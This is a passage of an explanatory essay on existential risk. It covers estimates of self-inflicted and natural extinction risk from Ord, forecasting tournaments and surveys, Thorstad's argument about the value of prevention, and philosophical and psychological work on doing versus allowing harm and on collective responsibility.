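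Modern conditions have also increased some natural dangers. Air travel, for example, can spread a new virus. If natural diseases now have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, the ceiling implies that modern conditions have multiplied the danger at least 14 times, so most of it would be self-made.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to argue that self-inflicted risk is larger. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the crisis between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their highest ceiling for natural risk. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an illustrative assumption, and Kennedy's odds were a guess about an exceptional year. The authors say that their conclusion about self-inflicted risks is far more speculative than their ceilings.

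### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord gave his own estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the following hundred years. Where a row lists several causes, the chance applies to each of them.

| Chance in 100 years | Self-inflicted causes | Natural causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | **All self-inflicted causes together** | – |
| 1 in 10 | AI whose goals do not match those of humans | – |
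| 1 in 30 | Engineered pandemics; risks nobody has foreseen | – |
| 1 in 50 | Other self-inflicted risks | – |
| 1 in 1,000 | Climate change; nuclear war; other damage to the environment | – |
| 1 in 10,000 | "Naturally" arising pandemics | Supervolcano; **all natural causes together** |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | – | Asteroid or comet |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | – | Exploding star |

These numbers are one author's judgement. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they show "the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability", and raises the concern that readers will anchor on them anyway. The numbers also cover existential catastrophe, which includes more than extinction, so the chance that everyone dies should be lower. The estimate for unforeseen risks is the hardest to defend. Ord puts the risk from dangers that nobody has yet described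 at 1 in 30, over thirty times his estimate for nuclear war. Past surprises give some reason to expect more of them, but they give no reason to choose 1 in 30 over 1 in 300.

Even so, the estimates don't need to be very accurate to show which total is larger. Ord's natural total amounts to about 1 in a million per year, close to the strictest ceiling from the survival record. If his self-inflicted total were a hundred times too high, the correct figure would be 1 in 600 per century, still about 17 times the natural total. We can therefore be much more confident that most of the risk is self-made than that the risk is 1 in 6.

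Ord reviewed four of the risks in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024. He thought climate risk had fallen, partly because the world was no longer heading for the worst emissions scenario. Climate scientists had also narrowed Charney's range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide to 2.5–4 °C. He pointed out that cutting emissions had reduced the danger, while better measurements had shown that it was smaller all along. He thought nuclear risk had risen, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a likely new arms race, and collapsing funding for work on arms control. On pandemics, he noted that vaccine development had become much faster, but that institutions were weak and research on making viruses more dangerous continued.

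He also found the picture for AI mixed. Companies were racing, but governments had begun to pay attention. Language models had learned a lot about human values from human writing, and they were not by nature agents that pursue goals. This last point is less reassuring now that companies have turned language models into agents.

Ord gave no new numbers, explaining that he had mostly rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and that none had changed by that much. With estimates this coarse, a risk could double without changing the number in the table.

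### The tournament of 2022

Ord worked alone, but the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament collected estimates from many people who had to defend them. It ran from June to October 2022, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports the results. The organisers recruited 80 experts on the various dangers and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them within their own group, and then joined mixed teams. They could revise their answers throughout, and the organisers offered prizes for accuracy and persuasive reasoning. For questions about the distant future, the organisers scored people on how well they predicted other participants' answers, which rewards knowing what others think more directly than it rewards being right.

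A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000, so a few people could still be alive. The medians by 2100 were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
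| Extinction caused by engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% |

Both groups considered AI the most likely cause, and both put the total far above Ord's estimate of 0.01 per cent for natural risk. They disagreed most about engineered pathogens, for which the experts' median was a hundred times the other group's. Estimates also varied widely between individuals. According to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the participants' estimates of extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent, even after excluding the lowest and highest 5 per cent of answers.

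Months of argument hardly brought the groups closer. Yet the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators. They disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would eventually do, so events in the next few years may not settle the dispute.

Superforecasters earned their track record mainly on short-range political and economic questions, and they have done less well on AI. In a 2025 review of the tournament's early questions, the Institute reported that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The miss is a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate somewhat, at least where it depended on AI advancing slowly, but it doesn't show that they misjudged how dangerous such systems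 would be.

### Newer surveys

The closest recent survey is the ninth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and is reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Panellists estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity, given different rates of AI progress before 2030. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. With rapid progress, the chance of a catastrophe from any cause was 15 per cent, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI.

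These figures don't convert directly into a probability of extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median for extinction was about a third of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was about a ninth. Applying those ratios to the 10 per cent figure suggests a probability of extinction of roughly 1 to 3 per cent, but this calculation combines different questions, people and years. It is only a rough check that the newer survey doesn't contradict the older one.

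Other surveys ask about extinction together with permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2023 and obtained medians of 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports a median of 25 per cent by 2100 among 59 respondents at a meeting on existential security in February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent.

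*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. Someone could want this whether they put the risk at 1 per cent or 50 per cent, so the result doesn't show how large the researchers think the risk is.

### How counting omissions changes the split

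So far the natural column has included every danger that starts without human help. But if people could avert such a danger and fail to, the resulting extinction is partly their own doing. The part of a natural risk that people avert disappears, the part they could avert but don't counts as self-made, and the part nobody could avert remains natural.

Let *S* be the risk from human activity, *N* the natural risk that remains after whatever people are doing about it, and *a* the fraction of *N* that they could still avert but will not. Then

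*self-made share = (S + aN) ÷ (S + N)*

With Ord's totals, *S* is 1 in 6 and *N* is 1 in 10,000, so the self-made share is 99.94 per cent, excluding omissions. The risk from asteroids is 1 in a million. If people could avert nine-tenths of that risk but neglect to, counting that portion as self-made raises the share by about 0.0005 of a percentage point. If the total risk is only 1 per cent, as the superforecasters thought, the increase is still about 0.01 of a point.

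Supervolcanoes make up nearly all of Ord's natural total. Nobody can stop an eruption, but enough stored food might keep some people alive through the years without harvests, so failing to store it could also count as an omission. Even if people could have averted every natural risk in the table, the self-made share would rise only from 99.94 to 100 per cent. Whether omissions count matters for judging responsibility, but it barely changes the estimate for this century.

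Failing to prevent natural extinction could matter more over longer periods. Suppose people eliminated nearly all the risks they create but did nothing about the natural ones. At 1 in 10,000 per century, natural risk would add up to a 63 per cent chance of extinction over a million years. Most of the remaining self-made risk would then come from this failure to act.

### Can anyone know these probabilities?

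The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of similar houses, but there is no comparable set of civilisations that built advanced AI. There is also no tested theory for calculating the risk, like the one used to predict asteroid orbits. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and writing them as percentages makes them look like measurements.

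A government cannot avoid judging how likely a danger is, because ignoring it amounts to treating its probability as close to zero. But that does not make a survey median reliable. The estimates are more useful for checking whether a decision would change anywhere within their range. The precaution discussed earlier was worth taking if the danger had more than a 1 in 500 (0.2 per cent) chance of being real. For AI, the experts' 3 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent are both above that threshold, so the precaution would be worth taking on either estimate. For engineered pathogens, 1 per cent is above the threshold and 0.01 per cent is below it, so somebody would have to find out more before deciding.

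The estimates also depend on who answers. People who attend a meeting on existential security, or make a career of the subject, were probably worried already. Sceptics often decline to give a number, which pushes published averages up. The tournament partly avoids this problem, because the organisers chose superforecasters for their accuracy, and they too ranked AI first. Their figures were much lower, which suggests that selection may explain a good deal of the high estimates, though specialists' greater knowledge of the subject could also explain some of the gap.

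Wording can matter even more. Members of the public gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance of extinction by 2100 when researchers asked for a percentage, but 1 in 30 million when researchers asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that the framing of questions like those in the 2023 survey of AI researchers promotes alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the group assigned three versions of the question at random, and that all three produced medians of 5 or 10 per cent. The wording of a single version therefore can't explain the results, but something all the versions share, such as mentioning extinction, still could.

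In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. Small probabilities are especially hard to test. *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the 2022 results, compares forecasts of 3 per cent and 0.4 per cent for extinction by 2100. Nobody would be left to collect the prize if humanity died out, and survival would barely help to decide between the forecasts. Someone who began with equal confidence in both would end up at about 49 to 51, slightly favouring the lower one.

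Khlaaf's objection applies more to some estimates than others. Our survival until 2036 would be strong evidence against a 99 per cent estimate of extinction by then, but very weak evidence against a 10 per cent estimate. Forecasters can also make predictions about smaller events. The 2026 panel's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion in damage. Such predictions will show who understands the technology, but they will provide only indirect evidence about extinction, since someone could judge accidents well and still be wrong about whether any accident could kill everyone.

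### Does a higher risk make prevention more valuable?

Most people assume that the greater the danger, the more it is worth spending to reduce it. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this in *High risk, low reward* (2023). In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk *r*, and extinction ends everything. The expected value of the future is then

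*V = v × (1 − r) ÷ r*

If the risk is 20 per cent per century, humanity probably won't last long, so the future is worth only four centuries, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later centuries as they were. It raises the chance of surviving this century by *f × r*. Survival is worth this century plus the expected future after it, which comes to *v ÷ r*. Multiplying the two gives the value of the policy:

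*(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v*

The value of cutting the risk by a given proportion does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20 per cent risk is worth the same as halving a 2 per cent risk, and even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one extra century. A cut of a given number of percentage points, however, is worth less when the risk is higher. Taking one point off the risk is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20 per cent, and half a century when it is 2 per cent.

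Thorstad then tries assumptions that are more favourable to prevention. If later centuries are better than earlier ones, every reduction in risk is worth more, but the gain is much larger where risk is low. A policy that cut the risk by a tenth in every future century would still be worth only five-ninths of a century if the risk began at 20 per cent per century.

The assumption that helps most is that risk is high for a few centuries and then falls permanently to a low level. Writers on the subject call the dangerous period the "time of perils". The table shows the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20 per cent during that period.

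| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Prevention is therefore extremely valuable only if the danger passes soon and almost completely. In that case, a higher present risk can make prevention more valuable. If two dangerous centuries are followed by a very safe future, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth about eight times as much as cutting a 2 per cent risk by a tenth.

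Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass in this way. He considers three reasons people give for expecting it:

- Humanity may become wiser. Thorstad replies that the improvements anyone has described are too modest. Uniting all nations, for example, might make them care about twenty times as much, when risk would have to fall much further.
- Richer societies may spend more on safety, as they do on clean air. The economic model behind this hope, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the largest risks come from new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend their money optimally.
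- People may settle other planets. This would protect them against asteroids and volcanoes, but a hostile AI or an engineered disease could probably follow them to Mars.

He sets aside a fourth reason, that advanced AI might itself end the danger, for instance by helping a single authority to manage the other risks. This is a large omission, because many of the people most worried about AI also expect it to transform everything else. Creating such AI may also be a one-off danger, which would be over once humanity had survived it. But Ord's other self-inflicted risks would still come to about 9 per cent per century, so something would have to reduce those too.

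*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. This is a good objection to relying on a single model. If someone gives only a 1 per cent chance to the most favourable case in the table, in which the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01 per cent, that chance adds 1.6 centuries to the expected value of the policy, sixteen times the figure from the simplest model. Thorstad could answer that even 1 per cent needs an argument, and that letting small chances of vast benefits outweigh everything else leads back to Pascal's wager.

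The same reply suggests that the yearly risk may be much lower than the 0.1 per cent the economist Nicholas Stern assumed in his work on climate change. A lower risk would make the future longer and more valuable, which strengthens the case for prevention. But this defence of prevention gives up the pessimistic belief that the risk is high, as Thorstad says its defenders should.

Thorstad's argument reduces *L*, the size of the loss in the formula for precautions, but does not change *p*. He allows that some efforts may be worth their cost for the sake of people now alive. There are about 8 billion of them, so lowering this century's risk of extinction by one percentage point would prevent 80 million deaths on average, not counting anyone born later.

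## Judging who is responsible, and whether an omission counts as much as an act

Counting neglected natural dangers as self-made hardly changes the size of the risk this century, but it may change who deserves blame. Everyone would be dead whether a space agency ignored an asteroid it could have deflected or a laboratory released a lethal virus. Most people would probably condemn the laboratory more harshly. Whether they would be right depends on an old dispute over whether doing harm is worse than allowing it.

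### Doing harm and allowing it

Doing and allowing are not quite the same as acting and omitting. The British philosopher Philippa Foot pointed out that an actor spoils a performance by failing to turn up. In her account, one of several in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, people do harm if they start the sequence of events that leads to it, or keep that sequence going when it would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm if they fail to stop the sequence, or if they remove something that would have stopped it.

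On Foot's account, a government that dismantled a working asteroid defence would only be allowing the next impact. Other philosophers count every removal of a barrier as doing harm. Jeff McMahan takes a position in between, which depends on who provided the barrier, whether it was already working and whether it needed continuing effort. On his view, a state that stopped paying for the constant upkeep its own defence system needed would be allowing harm, while a state that sabotaged somebody else's system would be doing harm. McMahan's view seems closest to what most people would say.

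Foot thought the difference mattered because the right not to suffer interference is normally stronger than the right to receive help. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended this ranking. He argued that if others could kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would in effect belong to the community and not to him. Quinn held that doing harm takes more to justify than allowing it, but that an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die may be equally bad. He compared this to privacy, where the police may enter a home on weaker grounds than a neighbour may, but a police break-in with no grounds is, if anything, worse than a neighbour's.

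James Rachels challenged the distinction in 1975 with two stories. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones intends to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to die. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Shelly Kagan also rejects the distinction, but thinks this conclusion doesn't follow from the stories, because a factor that makes no difference in one case can matter in another.

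Kagan objects that nobody has defined the distinction between doing harm and allowing it in a way that both fits our judgements and matters morally. On one definition, a man merely allows a death if it would have happened even if he had never existed. Suppose a new king refuses food to his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance, and the brother starves. If the king had never existed, his brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well. By this definition the king killed his brother, when he clearly only let him die.

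Jonathan Bennett proposed that people do harm if most of the ways they could have behaved would have avoided it, and allow harm if most would have led to it. This count has no obvious moral importance, and Bennett concluded that it has none. He thought killing usually seems worse than letting die only because it is usually easier to avoid. But in an example of Quinn's, if a man called Henry keeps perfectly still, dust will settle on an electrical circuit and set off a fatal explosion. Almost any movement would prevent it, so under Bennett's definition Henry does harm by sitting still, though most of us would say he allows it. Bennett may therefore have shown only that his own version of the distinction is unimportant.

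Many self-inflicted dangers fall between doing and allowing because people start them and then fail to stop them. Nathan Hanna discusses someone who poisons a teapot in the morning and can still warn the victim in the afternoon. Normally a person who can save either one stranger or five should save the five, but the poisoner apparently has to warn her victim even if she could save five drowning people instead. But if an innocent person is blocking the road, she may not run them over to deliver the warning. Her duty is stronger than a bystander's but weaker than the duty not to kill. States that keep the arsenals they built, and countries whose past emissions are still warming the Earth, are in a similar position, and they owe more than countries that could help but didn't create the danger.

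### When everyone is a victim, including those who decide

Most of these examples set some people's lives against others'. Extinction is different because anyone killed by a protective measure might have died without it. Suppose that deflecting an asteroid would drop fragments that kill a million people. If the asteroid would otherwise certainly kill everyone, those people have little ground for complaint, since they would die either way. If it has only a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, they would probably have survived without the deflection, so they have a stronger objection, even though the deflection would prevent 80 million deaths on average. The distinction between doing and allowing harm therefore matters more when extinction is less certain.

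The size of the loss also narrows the moral difference between causing extinction and failing to prevent it. Killing everyone is almost impossible to justify, and so is letting everyone die when a moderate effort would have saved them. By Quinn's reasoning, a government that ignored a preventable impact to save money could be as blameworthy as one that caused an extinction through similar carelessness.

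The distinction between killing and letting die still matters when the same number of people would die either way. Frances Kamm imagines a runaway trolley heading for five people, and a bystander who could divert it towards five others. If killing were no worse than letting die, either choice would be permissible. Kamm thinks the bystander clearly must not divert the trolley. By the same reasoning, nobody should deploy a safeguard that is as likely to kill everyone as the danger it removes.

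The sacrifice a rescue would require normally counts as an excuse for not attempting it. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of Woollard's book, gives the example of a man who may apparently let a child drown if he would die saving the child, but may not push a child into a pond to save himself. Extinction largely removes this excuse, because a rescuer who does nothing dies too. The excuse still applies if the danger will arrive after the people deciding are dead, or if the danger is only possible but the sacrifice needed to prevent it is certain. Both are usually true of the dangers that governments have to consider.

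Being among the victims doesn't excuse harming the others. A pilot who deliberately crashes a full airliner kills himself and murders his passengers. People can waive their own right against harm, but not someone else's, a problem that also arises with advanced AI. Extinction would be "self-inflicted" only for the species as a whole, because someone else would have inflicted the harm on nearly every person who died.

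One objection to the distinction between acts and omissions concerns the distant future. Almost everything we do, such as driving to the shops, will eventually contribute to deaths that nobody can foresee, if only by changing who meets whom and who is later born. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, we should therefore do as little as possible. Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify only when the act raises somebody's risk, judged in advance. This limit is sensible, because driving to the shops doesn't noticeably raise anyone's risk of dying in the year 3000, while releasing a dangerous technology raises the risk to people alive now.

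### The vaccination experiments

Psychologists have tested whether people prefer harmful omissions to equally or less harmful acts, a tendency they call omission bias. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, told 53 undergraduates about a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent all those deaths but would kill some children, not necessarily the same ones. The students gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they thought the government should make vaccination compulsory. Any rate up to 9 in 10,000 would have saved lives overall, but only 9 per cent of the students went that high. 57 per cent chose a rate between 1 and 8, and 23 per cent would accept no deaths from the vaccine.

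The students became much more willing to act when they learned that the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway, and 47 per cent then accepted the maximum rate. Their reaction fits the asteroid example, in which killing people matters less if they would have died anyway.

In the second experiment, 28 students answered both as parents and as citizens judging a law. On average they accepted about 5.5 vaccine deaths in 10,000 for their own child and 5.75 for the law, roughly half the risk from the disease. Ritov and Baron then told them that some children were especially vulnerable to the vaccine, that no test could identify these children, and that the overall risk was unchanged. The average for the students' own child fell to 4.35, and to 3.2 when the description gave a chemical in the child's body as the cause. Telling students about a similar group of children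 vulnerable to the flu had no significant effect. A third experiment, with 30 students, confirmed that only uncertainty about the vaccine made people more reluctant to vaccinate.

The fourth experiment reversed the question by asking forty students how many children the flu would have to kill before they would vaccinate their own child.

| Deaths from the vaccine per 100,000 | Average deaths from flu required per 100,000 | Ratio |
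|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,584 | 258 to 1 |
| 100 | 4,316 | 43 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 10,693 | 11 to 1 |

A few very high answers can raise an average like this, so the ratios may exaggerate the typical student's reluctance. Ritov and Baron write that most of their subjects showed no bias, which is hard to reconcile with their first experiment. In a pilot study, one student admitted that it "sounds strange" but explained that they would feel more responsible for a death from the vaccine than for a death from flu.

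Connolly and Reb later challenged the vaccination studies in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, questioning whether the reluctance really involved an omission or a bias. Critics have also objected that balancing one death rate against another is artificial, and that a plain choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating would be a better test. To study parents' real decisions, Asch, Baron and colleagues sent 200 surveys to subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping-cough vaccine, as described in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*. These readers may have had unusually firm opinions. More recently, *No Evidence that Omission and Confirmation Biases Affect the Perception and Recall*, by Jiménez, Tehrani and Mesoudi, found no sign that omission bias changes what people notice and remember about vaccines.

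The evidence is better for judgements of blame. In a 1991 experiment by Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the restaurant's salad dressing. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing while his opponent orders it. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the experiment with 313 Americans. Each participant saw only one ending, so nobody could compare the two. Participants still rated the recommendation as more immoral, by 0.45 to 0.47 of a standard deviation. At that size, a random person judging the act would be harsher than a random person judging the omission about 62 per cent of the time. Participants also saw the act as more intentional and as more of a cause. They expected more regret after inaction, whereas the classic finding is that people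 expect more regret after action.

FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, a page in a catalogue of replications, lists this as a successful replication of the 1991 study and the only one recorded. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), which combined 21 samples, put the overall effect at 0.45, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for morality and blame than for decisions, and some tests suggested that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished. So people do tend to blame acts more than omissions, but the effect is moderate, and its influence on their choices is less certain.

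### What the experiments say about which view is right

Ritov and Baron think the reluctance is a mistake. If someone must either kill five people or let ten die, and chance picks the victims from the same population, everyone in that population is twice as likely to die from the omission as from the act, and so would prefer the act. They add that philosophers who defend the distinction between acts and omissions by appealing to intuition beg the question, since the reliability of intuition is what is in dispute.

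This argument supports vaccination well, but it is weaker as an objection to the distinction between acts and omissions. A vaccine that kills fewer children than the flu lowers the risk to every child, as far as anyone can tell beforehand. Under Unruh's rule, there is then no special objection to doing harm, so someone who accepts the distinction can still agree that the parents should vaccinate. Cases in which an act endangers some people to protect others are harder, because the claim that one should simply minimise deaths also needs a defence there, which an experiment can't supply.

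Other experiments cast doubt on the intuitions more directly. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two plans for dealing with a disease expected to kill 600. The first plan was preferred to a gamble by 72 per cent of people when told it would "save 200", but by only 22 per cent when told that "400 will die". Perhaps people object more to acts than to omissions merely because they see the results of acts as losses and the results of omissions as missed gains. Kamm answers with a case in which everyone faces a loss. A driver is taking five healthy people to receive an antidote before poisonous snakes reach the town, and can arrive in time only by running over someone in the road. Killing that person still seems wrong. Her example suggests that wording does not explain everything, though it also relies on an intuition.

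The findings are more useful for predicting what officials will do. An official who expects more blame for a harmful precaution than for a harmful delay has a reason to delay, whatever the correct moral view is. Ritov and Baron mention the seeding of hurricanes, a proposed method of weakening them. Policy-makers could defend doing nothing even if seeding would have reduced the damage, because seeding would have harmed different people, and policy-makers would have had to answer to them. But Ritov and Baron also report that people in positions of responsibility sometimes show the opposite bias, towards action.

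### Who "humanity" is

Blaming humanity for an omission assumes that humanity could have acted. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. A company or a state can form goals and beliefs and act on them, even as its members change. List and Pettit hold a group responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes.

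A group can fail in a way that none of its members did. Suppose that three regulators must halt a project if it is dangerous and a halt would work. The first believes both. The second believes the project is dangerous but a halt would fail, and the third believes the project is safe but a halt would work. A majority accepts each reason for a halt, yet the committee votes two to one against halting. Each regulator voted consistently, so the fault lies in the committee's procedure, and it makes sense to hold the committee responsible and change its rules.

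Humanity has no procedure for committing itself to a decision in the way a board commits a company. The United Nations can debate a danger, but it can't commit all its members to a remedy. By List and Pettit's conditions, humanity is not an agent, so nobody can blame it as they would blame a company.

The American philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that blame may not require an organised group. In her paper "Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?", passengers in a subway car watch one person beat and strangle another. Together they could easily stop the attacker. Held holds these strangers responsible for doing nothing because any reasonable person could see what to do. In another case, bystanders could free a man from a collapsed building but disagree about how to do it, and he dies. Held blames them for failing to organise themselves and choose a method, though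 perhaps not for failing to use the right one, since it wasn't obvious.

Later philosophers disagree about whether this blame belongs to the group or to its members. In *Group Duties* (2019), Stephanie Collins argues that only groups with a way of making decisions can have duties, and that members of other groups each have a duty to work towards forming such a group. Anne Schwenkenbecher, in *Getting Our Act Together* (2021), thinks unorganised people can hold an obligation jointly if they have reason to ask what "we" should do as well as what "I" should do. The dispute makes less practical difference than it seems, because on both accounts a person who cannot succeed alone should start recruiting others.

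### A hundred parties, none of whom acts

Suppose 100 parties, such as states or companies, all know of a danger that would kill everyone. Any 60 of them could avert it if each made a moderate sacrifice. They can communicate and have time to act. None acts, and everyone dies. This meets the conditions set out earlier for a real omission, provided that 60 of them could have agreed.

Each party can truthfully say that acting alone would have changed nothing, since one is far short of the 60 needed. If that were a complete excuse, nobody would be to blame for an easily avoidable failure that killed everyone. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. He held responsible the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by acting differently. Here that group has 60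 members, but there are about 10²⁸ possible groups of that size and no reason to single one out, so the natural conclusion is that all 100 parties share the blame.

The excuse is also weaker before the disaster than after it. A party's action decides the outcome if exactly 59 of the other 99 act. If the others decide independently, the chance of that is as follows:

| Chance that each other party acts | Chance that one more party decides the outcome |
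|---|---|
| 10% | About 1 in 10³³ |
| 50% | 1.3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 90% | About 1 in 600 trillion |

At 50 per cent, acting would save about 100 million of 8 billion people on average, which would justify a very large sacrifice. At 10 per cent, acting alone is almost certainly useless, but a party can still try to change what the others expect by promising to act if at least 59 others promise the same. It gives up almost nothing if too few join. Governments use such thresholds in treaties. The Paris climate agreement, for example, took effect only after at least 55 parties, accounting for at least 55 per cent of global emissions, had joined. A party that never makes or answers such a promise has no excuse for failing to act.

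Even with a threshold, each party is tempted to leave the work to others. Once 60 parties have agreed, the other 40 get the same safety without contributing, so each party would rather be among the 40. This could make the agreement fail, even though everyone wants it to succeed. It would be fairer for each of the 100 parties to contribute three-fifths of what each of the 60 would have, if the remedy can be divided that way.

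Blame becomes less equal when some parties refuse. If 45 of 100 parties announce that they will never take part, the remaining 55 cannot succeed, and they are blameless if they tried to persuade the rest. If only 35 refuse, the other 65 could still avert the disaster, and not doing so counts as a failure as much as before. In a real negotiation, one large state may also have as much power as twenty small ones, and its refusal alone may make success impossible.

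### Whom "we" leaves out

Critics object that talk of humanity hides these differences. *Endgame Philosophy* draws on the German philosopher Theodor Adorno, who warned that "humanity" can become jargon that makes self-interest look like public service while hunger and domination continue. The chapter also cites Kyle Powys Whyte, a Potawatomi scholar, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already lived through much of what others now fear from climate change, including forced relocation and ecosystem collapse. Saying that "we" face an unprecedented danger therefore seems to leave them out.

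Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, apply the objection to the people who study existential risk. They argue that the field's dominant approach, which measures a catastrophe by the future value it would destroy, reflects the values of a small minority, though its proponents claim to speak for everyone. The main research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of the money comes from very rich donors. Cremer and Kemp add that the approach suits elites who are contributing to the risk. They want researchers to study the possible causes of a catastrophe separately from the question of whether extinction would be bad, and they want a much wider range of people to judge which risks are worth taking. They concede that being unrepresentative doesn't make a moral view false. It doesn't make an estimate of risk wrong either, though it is a reason to check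 whose interests the estimate serves.

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of societal collapse, Luke Kemp puts the blame on small groups that compete for power and profit, not on human nature. The record partly supports him. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and two of them own nearly nine-tenths of the warheads. Richard Heede calculated in 2014 that 63 per cent of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions since 1751 came from the products and operations of 90 fossil-fuel and cement producers. A subsistence farmer who has never voted on any of this could be a victim of human self-destruction but is hardly responsible for it. Hannah Arendt warned that where everyone is guilty, nobody is, and blaming "humanity" may help governments and companies with much to answer for avoid blame.

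Heede's figure also shows the limits of the objection. The 90 producers supplied the fuel, but most of those emissions came from their many customers burning it, and closing the producers overnight would have left billions of people without power or transport. Remedies often need wide cooperation even when a few actors could cause the danger on their own. A ban on mirror bacteria, for example, would achieve little if one capable country stayed out. A collective description is therefore necessary for saying who is in danger and whose cooperation a remedy needs, but it is a poor way of saying who caused the danger. That requires naming the states, companies and officials, and saying what each knew and could have done.

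### Whether a self-inflicted end would be worse

Who is to blame for extinction is a separate question from how bad it would be. In *Human Extinction* (2024), the philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct. Going extinct could involve terror, pain and billions of early deaths. Being extinct involves no suffering, because nobody is left, but it may involve losses, such as the future people and achievements Parfit had in mind.

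Torres sorts opinions by how they judge the absence of humanity, as distinct from the process of dying out. On "equivalence" views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process is bad. Torres broadly holds this view, but thinks a violent extinction would be worse than other catastrophes in more than its death toll, because people who knew that everything was ending would lose the usual comfort that life goes on. On "further-loss" views, the absence of humanity is an additional evil, perhaps by far the greater one. "Pro-extinctionists" think the world would be better without us, though most of them reject violent means of bringing that about.

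None of these views makes the cause of an extinction important in itself. If an asteroid and an engineered virus killed the same people equally painfully and ended the same future, the two outcomes would be equally bad. If someone had released the virus deliberately or carelessly, they would also have done something wrong, and some people might find it more painful to die through betrayal than through bad luck. But death by asteroid could also involve betrayal, if people had neglected the threat.

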